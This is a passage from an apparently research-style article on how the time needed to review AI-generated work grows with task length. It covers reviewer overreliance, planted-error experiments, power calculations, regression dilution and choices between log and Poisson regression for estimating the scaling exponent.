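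If reviewers behave this way, an average review time combines people who check with people who don't, and its exponent depends partly on how many people check at all. At an error rate of 30%, the reviewer's instructions make a full check of nine figures worthwhile, because it takes 27 minutes and the expected loss is 180 minutes. For a brief of 90 figures with the same 30% chance of one error, a full check would take 270 minutes, which is more than the expected loss. A reviewer who only ever checks everything or nothing would go from 27 minutes to zero as the work became ten times longer.

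Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the AI too much. In the model's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the extra missed errors. In the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer caught them all when it knew this, but when Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

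Lijo's experiment is weak evidence about people. It tested a single AI model that had the costs written into its instructions, so the all-or-nothing pattern may show only that the model did the arithmetic. People rarely know the error rate or the cost of a mistake, and they get tired. The errors were artificial, and nine lookups were certain to expose any of them, but checking a long report rarely gives that certainty. Every brief had nine figures, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the exponent.

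### How people decide what to check

Interviews suggest that people loosely weigh the benefits of checking against the time and effort it takes. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. These three factors roughly correspond to c, the reviewer's available time and the reviewer's estimate of q. Some chose to check less, while others noticed only later that they had done so, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

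Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. The participants readily spotted mistakes that caused a visible failure, but they often missed mistakes that passed the available checks and remained confident in the result. People who take the absence of a visible failure as evidence of a low error rate will check too little, even if they sensibly weigh the time spent checking against the harm from missed mistakes.

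This could especially distort review of long tasks. Suppose a reviewer learns from 4-hour tasks that 18% contain an error and assumes the same rate for a 160-hour project, where an error is almost certain. If κ and c grow with length, the reviewer checks for 10.2 hours instead of 15.9, and 4.7% of such projects are delivered with an error instead of 0.85%.

Professional developers describe similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Many judged an agent's work by its plan, by test results or by skimming, and some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. The time to read a plan or a test report may grow much more slowly than the work, so these habits would produce a low exponent, but reviewers would miss whatever the plan and the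 tests leave out.

The stakes made a large difference here too. One developer working on a larger system reported reading and approving every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. If prototypes are more or less common among long projects than among short tasks, the effect of stakes will look like an effect of length.

Some developers said they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. That can make total review time grow much faster than the task. Suppose a 10-hour task contains one error and a 100-hour task contains ten, and the agent corrects them one at a time. The short task needs two full reviews and the long one needs eleven, each ten times as long, so total review time is 55 times as long and the exponent is about 1.7. If the reviewer instead reports all the errors together, both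 tasks need two reviews and the exponent is 1.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly avoided long reviews by splitting the work into small tasks they could test separately. Each small task adds start-up time, and somebody still has to check that the pieces fit together. Because the tasks were small, we can't tell from the interviews whether the same people would read every line of a month-long project or rely even more on its plan and tests.

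## How a study could estimate the exponent

Records of peer review, code review and legal review don't separate the time reviewers needed from the time they chose to spend, so estimating the exponent for review at a fixed standard requires an experiment. Researchers would usually analyse the results by regressing log review time on log task length, but most problems with that regression make the estimated exponent too low.

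### What flattens the line

A fixed start-up time flattens the fitted line even if every measurement is perfect, as in the earlier examples with a 30-minute start-up. Time limits have a similar effect. Suppose a review needs 6 minutes per hour of task length but reviewers stop after an hour. Tasks of 1, 10 and 100 hours then get 6, 60 and 60 minutes of review, and the fitted exponent is 0.5 instead of 1.

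Researchers can accidentally create a time limit when they clean their data. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which compared ways of helping people check facts, removed a few tasks that took raters longer than an hour. That is reasonable for finding out which kind of help takes more time. In a study of task length, the same cutoff would mainly remove reviews of long tasks, leaving only the unusually quick ones.

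If slow reviewers are the most likely to give up on a long task, the completed reviews will also make long tasks look quicker to check than they are. The code review experiment in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) used only five short files, partly because the researchers expected people to abandon longer reviews.

Including only tasks that the AI completed successfully can also bias the estimate. Suppose half of all tasks are routine and take 5 minutes of review per hour of task length, while the other half are tangled and take 15. The AI succeeds on 90% of routine and 60% of tangled 2-hour tasks, but on 80% of routine and 10% of tangled 20-hour tasks. Among the successes, review takes an average of 18 minutes for the 2-hour tasks and 122 minutes for the 20-hour ones. The apparent exponent is 0.83, although review time is proportional to length for both kinds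 of task.

Short and long tasks also differ in more than length. According to *Managing Verification Debt*, evaluation time can't be inferred from the length of an output, because it depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available, what the researcher knows and what happens if the result is wrong. These differences can bias the estimated slope in either direction. For example, if a company gives its longest projects to its most careful reviewers, the slope will be too steep.

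### How many reviews it takes

Reviews of equally long tasks take very different amounts of time, so a study needs enough of them to separate the slope from the noise. Assume that the residual spread, the standard deviation of log review time around the line, is 0.8. About two thirds of reviews then take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the line predicts. To tell an exponent of 0.8 from one of 1.0 with 80% power, using the usual 5% significance test, the number of independent reviews must be at least

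n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·0.8² / (0.2²·s²)

where s² is the variance of log task length. If lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 hours, s² is 1.77 and the study needs about 71 reviews. From 1 to 4 hours, s² is only 0.16 and it needs about 784.

The wide study takes slightly less review time. If review takes 27% of task length, as in the GDPval grading, its 71 reviews take about 410 hours in total and the 784 short ones about 460.

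The assumed spread of 0.8 is fairly cautious. In Lijo's reanalysis of METR's trial with experienced developers, the spread of log completion times was 0.60 to 0.66 after adjusting for how long the developers expected each issue to take. With a spread of 0.6, the wide study needs about 40 reviews. However, those are times for doing tasks, and review times may vary more because some reviewers skim.

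### Errors in measured length

The calculation assumes that the researcher knows each task's true length. In practice, somebody estimates it or times a few people. Random error in measured length flattens the slope, an effect called *regression dilution*. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the formula for it:

measured slope = true slope · s² / (s² + e²)

where e² is the variance of the error. Suppose the error in log length has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. A true slope of 1.0 then appears as 0.88 over the range from 1 to 100 hours, and as 0.39 over the range from 1 to 4. Somebody who studied only short tasks would conclude that review time grows much more slowly than length, when it is really proportional.

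Adding reviews would not correct the estimate. With 1,000 reviews over the wide range, the estimate of 0.88 would be about six standard errors below 1, so the study would wrongly reject proportional growth with great confidence.

Better measurement does help. If three people do each task and the researcher uses the geometric mean of their times, the error variance falls to a third, and the slopes become 0.95 and 0.66. Repeating the measurement for only some of the tasks takes less work. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) describes how to use such repeats to estimate the error and correct the slope. The correction assumes that the errors are random. If people consistently underestimate long tasks, the repeated estimates will agree and the slope will still be wrong.

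### Planted errors and time at equal detection

To compare reviews that are equally good, the researcher has to know which errors the work contains, and the usual solution is to plant them. For example, the researcher could take AI-made reports that would need 4, 12, 40 and 120 hours of human work, check them thoroughly, and insert errors. Each reviewer gets a randomly chosen time limit. The share of planted errors found at each limit gives a detection curve for each length, and the researcher reads off the time needed to reach, say, 80% detection. The exponent is the slope of that time against length when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

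Suppose reviewers with 60 minutes find 63% of the errors in the 4-hour reports and 18% of those in the 40-hour reports. With Lijo's search curve, the average time to find an error is about 60 minutes for the short reports and 302 for the long ones. Finding 80% of the errors would take 97 minutes for the short reports and 487 for the long ones, so the exponent is 0.7.

Lijo ran the experiment at one length, with an AI reviewer and budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups. The exponential curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line, with an average of 3.1 lookups to find an error. Repeating the test on briefs with 9, 36 and 144 figures would show how that average grows with length, and the same design would work with people.

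Several details of the planting can distort the result:

- **Type of error.** Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as Lijo warns. In his test, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, but only 44% to 67% of the other types. If the long reports contain more of the easy type, the exponent will be too low, so the mix has to be the same at every length.
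- **Position.** Fregnan and colleagues planted two defects in a five-file code change and asked 106 developers to review it. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers find a defect in the first file, that means about 26% find it in the last. The position of the other defect made no difference. The researcher should place errors at random points, or long pieces with late errors will look harder than they are.
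- **How common errors are.** In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI system had correctly extracted facts from science news articles, and the researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. A rate this high gives a lot of data per participant, but reviewers who meet an error in every third answer will probably look harder than they would at work.
- **False alarms.** A reviewer who objects to everything finds every error. The study has to count wrong objections too, and compare reviewers who make them at similar rates.

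Testing the sampling model requires a different outcome measure, because a reviewer who samples isn't trying to find most of the errors. The researcher should plant errors at different rates, such as 1% in some batches and 8% in others, and measure how long reviewers need at each batch size to accept or reject the same share of batches correctly.

### The same reviewer on short and long work

Having the same person review short and long versions of one task removes much of the variation caused by differences in reviewers' speed and in the kind of task. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) used a design close to this in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*. Each of their 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small code change and two larger ones.

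A study to estimate the exponent needs tasks of at least three lengths, and preferably five or six. With only two lengths, it couldn't tell whether a low exponent was really the effect of a fixed start-up time for each review. That is true even though 24 reviews, half of 1-hour tasks and half of 100-hour tasks, would be enough to tell an exponent of 0.8 from 1.0.

If a researcher extends an audit of 3 branch offices to 30, the study's design will make review time grow roughly in proportion, because the added offices are unrelated to the first three. A long project normally builds on its own earlier results, so a fairer method is to take one real project and give reviewers the work as it stood after the first stage, after the third and at the end.

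The same person can't review all three versions of a project, because each version contains the earlier ones and the reviewer would already know that material. Instead, each reviewer should get the early version of one project, the middle version of another and the final version of a third, with assignments that differ between reviewers.

The order of the tasks should also be random. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) assigned people to look for information in short or long videos, some with an AI assistant and some without, and everyone became faster in the second and third rounds. If reviewers always started with the shortest task, this practice effect would make the long tasks seem quicker to review than they are.

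The video study also shows why time alone can mislead. In the third round, people whose AI assistant gave deceptive answers were 1.5% slower than people without an assistant on short videos, but 24.1% faster on long ones. Their time therefore grew more slowly with video length, which is an advantage only if their answers were equally accurate.

### More links, the same size

A study can test the re-derivation model without long tasks by keeping the size of the work fixed and changing only the links between its steps.

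In the earlier example with 40 steps, a chain took 159 minutes to review, modules of five took 228 and fully linked work took 900. With a residual spread of 0.8, a study would need four reviewers per group to distinguish the chain from the fully linked work, but 78 per group to distinguish the chain from the modules. If everyone in a group reviews the same piece, the spread should be smaller, perhaps 0.4, and 20 per group would be enough to distinguish the chain from the modules.

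di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, ran the closest existing experiment. They gave 28 developers and students a change of about 100 lines across seven files, with three planted defects. The change combined a new feature with an unrelated restructuring. Half of the participants received everything as one pull request, and the other half received two separate ones.

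| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The individual times had standard deviations of 385 and 337 seconds, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 380 seconds (45%) or more. It therefore can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

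The group with two pull requests was 6% faster but also found fewer defects. Based on Lijo's search curve, it would have taken about 17% longer than the other group to reach the same detection rate. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they show that adjusting for detection can reverse a time comparison. The experiment also separated two unrelated changes, which is a weaker treatment than changing how the steps of one argument depend on each other.

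Davidson's study of hate-speech decisions shows that this type of design can work with enough people, since harder pairs of posts took longer to judge although all the posts were similar in length. However, the features Davidson varied together explained only 6.6% of the variation in individual decision times, after adjusting for how fast each person was, so a small sample could miss even a clear effect of difficulty.

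A study of links between findings in AI-made reports could start with one set of 40 findings and present it in three versions. In the first, each finding uses its own data. In the second, all of them rely on the same five definitions. In the third, each finding also uses the result of the one before. Reviewers would look for planted errors that are visible only when they compare two findings. Baum and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will struggle with these errors. Fregnan and colleagues describe those results as showing that working memory is associated with finding defects spread over several places, but only weakly with finding other defects.

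### Logging active time

In all these designs, the researcher should record active time, and two studies show how. Di Biase and colleagues let people work whenever they liked, recorded their screens and subtracted the breaks. Fregnan and colleagues logged which files were visible on each participant's screen, and found a significant difference between the time people spent on the first file and on the last.

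*U-Lens* (2026), a test of a tool that helps people check long AI answers, timed both the whole task and each check. With the tool, the average check took 2.65 minutes instead of 3.52, and the whole task took 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. Both fell by about a quarter, which is consistent with a lower time per step and an unchanged exponent. But participants could make only a limited number of checks, so their total time could not have grown much with the length of an answer.

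A log like this can also separate the start-up time from the rest of the review time. The reviewer first reads the brief and the source files, then opens the AI's work when ready, and the software records the two periods separately.

### What each model predicts

| Model | Time to find the same share of planted errors | Same reviewer, longer version | More links, same size | Active-time log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
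| Start-up cost plus constant per-step cost | Grows in proportion to length, after the start-up | Each added hour of work adds the same number of minutes | Little change | Same time per step early and late |
| Sampling | Grows in proportion; constant if the reviewer only has to accept or reject a batch | Same time for both, at the same tolerable error rate | No change, but the reviewer misses errors in the links | A fixed number of items opened |
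| Proof | Constant or nearly so, for errors the proof covers | Same time, if the statement to confirm is no longer | No change, because a computer checks the links | Most time on the statement and its definitions |
| Re-derivation | Grows faster than length | Each added hour adds more minutes than the last | Longer reviews | More time per step late in the work, with more returns to earlier parts |

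A slope near 1 wouldn't be enough to confirm the proportional model. If review time for long work followed a re-derivation pattern but reviewers also relied more on sampling as the work got longer, the two effects could cancel. This would be visible in the log, because reviewers who sample leave some pages unopened and reviewers who re-derive go back to earlier ones.

### Fitting the formula directly

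A researcher can avoid the start-up problem by fitting R = a + b·L^β instead of a straight line on logarithmic scales. The researcher estimates a, b and β together, usually by comparing the logarithm of each review time with the logarithm of the time the formula predicts, so that a review taking twice as long as predicted counts the same at every length.

It is hard to estimate a and β separately because a change in one can partly offset a change in the other. Suppose the true exponent is 1 and the start-up time equals the time needed to inspect 5 hours of work. Distinguishing an exponent of 0.8 from 1.0 over the range from 1 to 100 hours then takes about 850 reviews, compared with 71 when there is no start-up time. If the software logs the start-up time separately, the researcher can regress the log of the remaining inspection time on log length, and 71 reviews are enough again, provided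 the spread is still 0.8.

These numbers assume independent reviews, but one person usually does several, and several people may review the same task. A *mixed model* accounts for this by giving each reviewer and each task its own random deviation from the curve. It can also give each reviewer their own exponent.

The number of reviewers and the number of tasks both limit the study's statistical power. If reviewers' own exponents vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, a study with seven reviewers can't reach 80% power, however many reviews each of them does. Ten reviewers would need to do about 330 reviews in total, and twenty would need to do about 117. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time, the study needs at least 28 different tasks, however many people review each one.

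Ignoring the grouping of tasks by worker makes the results look more certain than they are. In Lijo's simulation with 16 workers who each did 15 tasks, a standard method that treated tasks as independent produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. Intervals from a method that left out one worker at a time contained it 95% of the time.

Existing experiments are small by these standards. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier controlled experiments on code review, including one with 11 participants and 22 reviews and one with 18 participants and 36 reviews. Its own experiment had 29 participants and 72 reviews. These experiments tested tools, not the effect of length. A study of the exponent would need about as many reviews as the largest one, spread over a far wider range of sizes.

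### Testing against an exponent of 1

Researchers who study cities have long had a similar dispute over whether quantities such as income or patents grow faster than population. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, fitted five statistical models to 15 data sets and found that the answer often depended on the model. For AIDS infections, the estimated exponent ranged from 0.61 to 1.13, so infections grew more slowly than population under one model and faster under another.

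The models differed mainly in their assumptions about noise, such as whether the variation around the curve grows with city size. Leitão and colleagues point out that a confidence interval for the exponent means little if the data don't fit the model used to calculate it, and that a high R² doesn't show that they fit.

Their alternative is to fit each model twice, with the exponent free and with it fixed at 1, and compare the fits using the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters. If fixing the exponent at 1 gives a better score, they call the growth linear. If freeing it improves the score by less than 6 points, they call the result inconclusive. They count an improvement of more than 6 points as strong evidence against linear growth.

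This test is stricter than the one in the power calculation. If the true exponent is 0.8, a study with 71 reviews would reject 1.0 at the 5% level 80% of the time, but would pass the 6-point threshold only about a third of the time. A study meant to persuade both sides should therefore include considerably more than 71 reviews.

### Log regression or Poisson regression

A regression on log time estimates how the *geometric* mean of review time grows, which describes a typical review. A manager who plans staffing needs the *arithmetic* mean, because that determines the total hours. The two can grow at different rates if review times vary proportionally more for long tasks than for short ones. For example, if the natural logs of review times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 1-hour tasks and 1.2 for 100-hour tasks, and the geometric mean grows with an exponent of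 0.9, the arithmetic mean grows with an exponent of about 1.03. The geometric mean then grows more slowly than task length, and the arithmetic mean grows slightly faster.

METR's trial found a 19% slowdown using the geometric mean. In Lijo's reanalysis, the arithmetic mean gives a larger slowdown of 24%, because times varied more when developers could use AI.

To estimate the arithmetic mean, Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *The Log of Gravity at 15*, recommend *Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood* (PPML), which compares observed and predicted times in minutes instead of logarithms. Despite its name, PPML doesn't require counts or Poisson-distributed data, only a correct formula for the mean. It can also use reviews that took zero minutes, which have no logarithm, although researchers studying how much time reviewers need should find out why those reviews took no time.

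Ordinary least squares on review time in minutes would also estimate the arithmetic mean, but Santos Silva and Tenreyro explain that it gives the most weight to the most variable observations, here probably the longest reviews, and can be too imprecise to be useful. The Poisson method can also fit a mean of the form a + b·L^β, though standard programs are set up for a simple power of L. *ppmlhdfe* (2019), a program for large data sets, can give each reviewer a separate baseline. Giving each task its own baseline as well would leave nothing for task length to explain.

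*PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (Egger, Ji and Wang, 2026) shows that PPML's usual confidence intervals are too narrow when a few observations are enormous, as in trade between countries. The paper keeps the PPML estimate but calculates the intervals by repeatedly analysing smaller random samples of the data. The usual intervals may also be too narrow for review times if a handful of reviews take weeks.

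A more basic weakness of PPML is that it assumes everyone has the same exponent. Munroe, Newton and Shah (2026), in *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias*, prove that if each unit has its own constant exponent, the geometric mean still follows a single power law but the arithmetic mean doesn't. They re-estimated 50 published economic results, and in 19 of them the exponent for the arithmetic mean differed significantly from the log-regression exponent. In four of those 19, the two exponents had opposite signs.

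Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of project. A 1-hour project of either kind takes 10 minutes to review, but review time grows with an exponent of 0.6 for one kind and 1.4 for the other. The geometric mean of review time grows with an exponent of exactly 1. The arithmetic mean grows with an exponent of 1.16 between project lengths of 1 and 10 hours and 1.35 between 10 and 100, because the second kind accounts for a growing share of the total. A company that fitted a single exponent to its short projects would underestimate the review hours it needs for long ones, so it should estimate the exponent separately for each kind of work.
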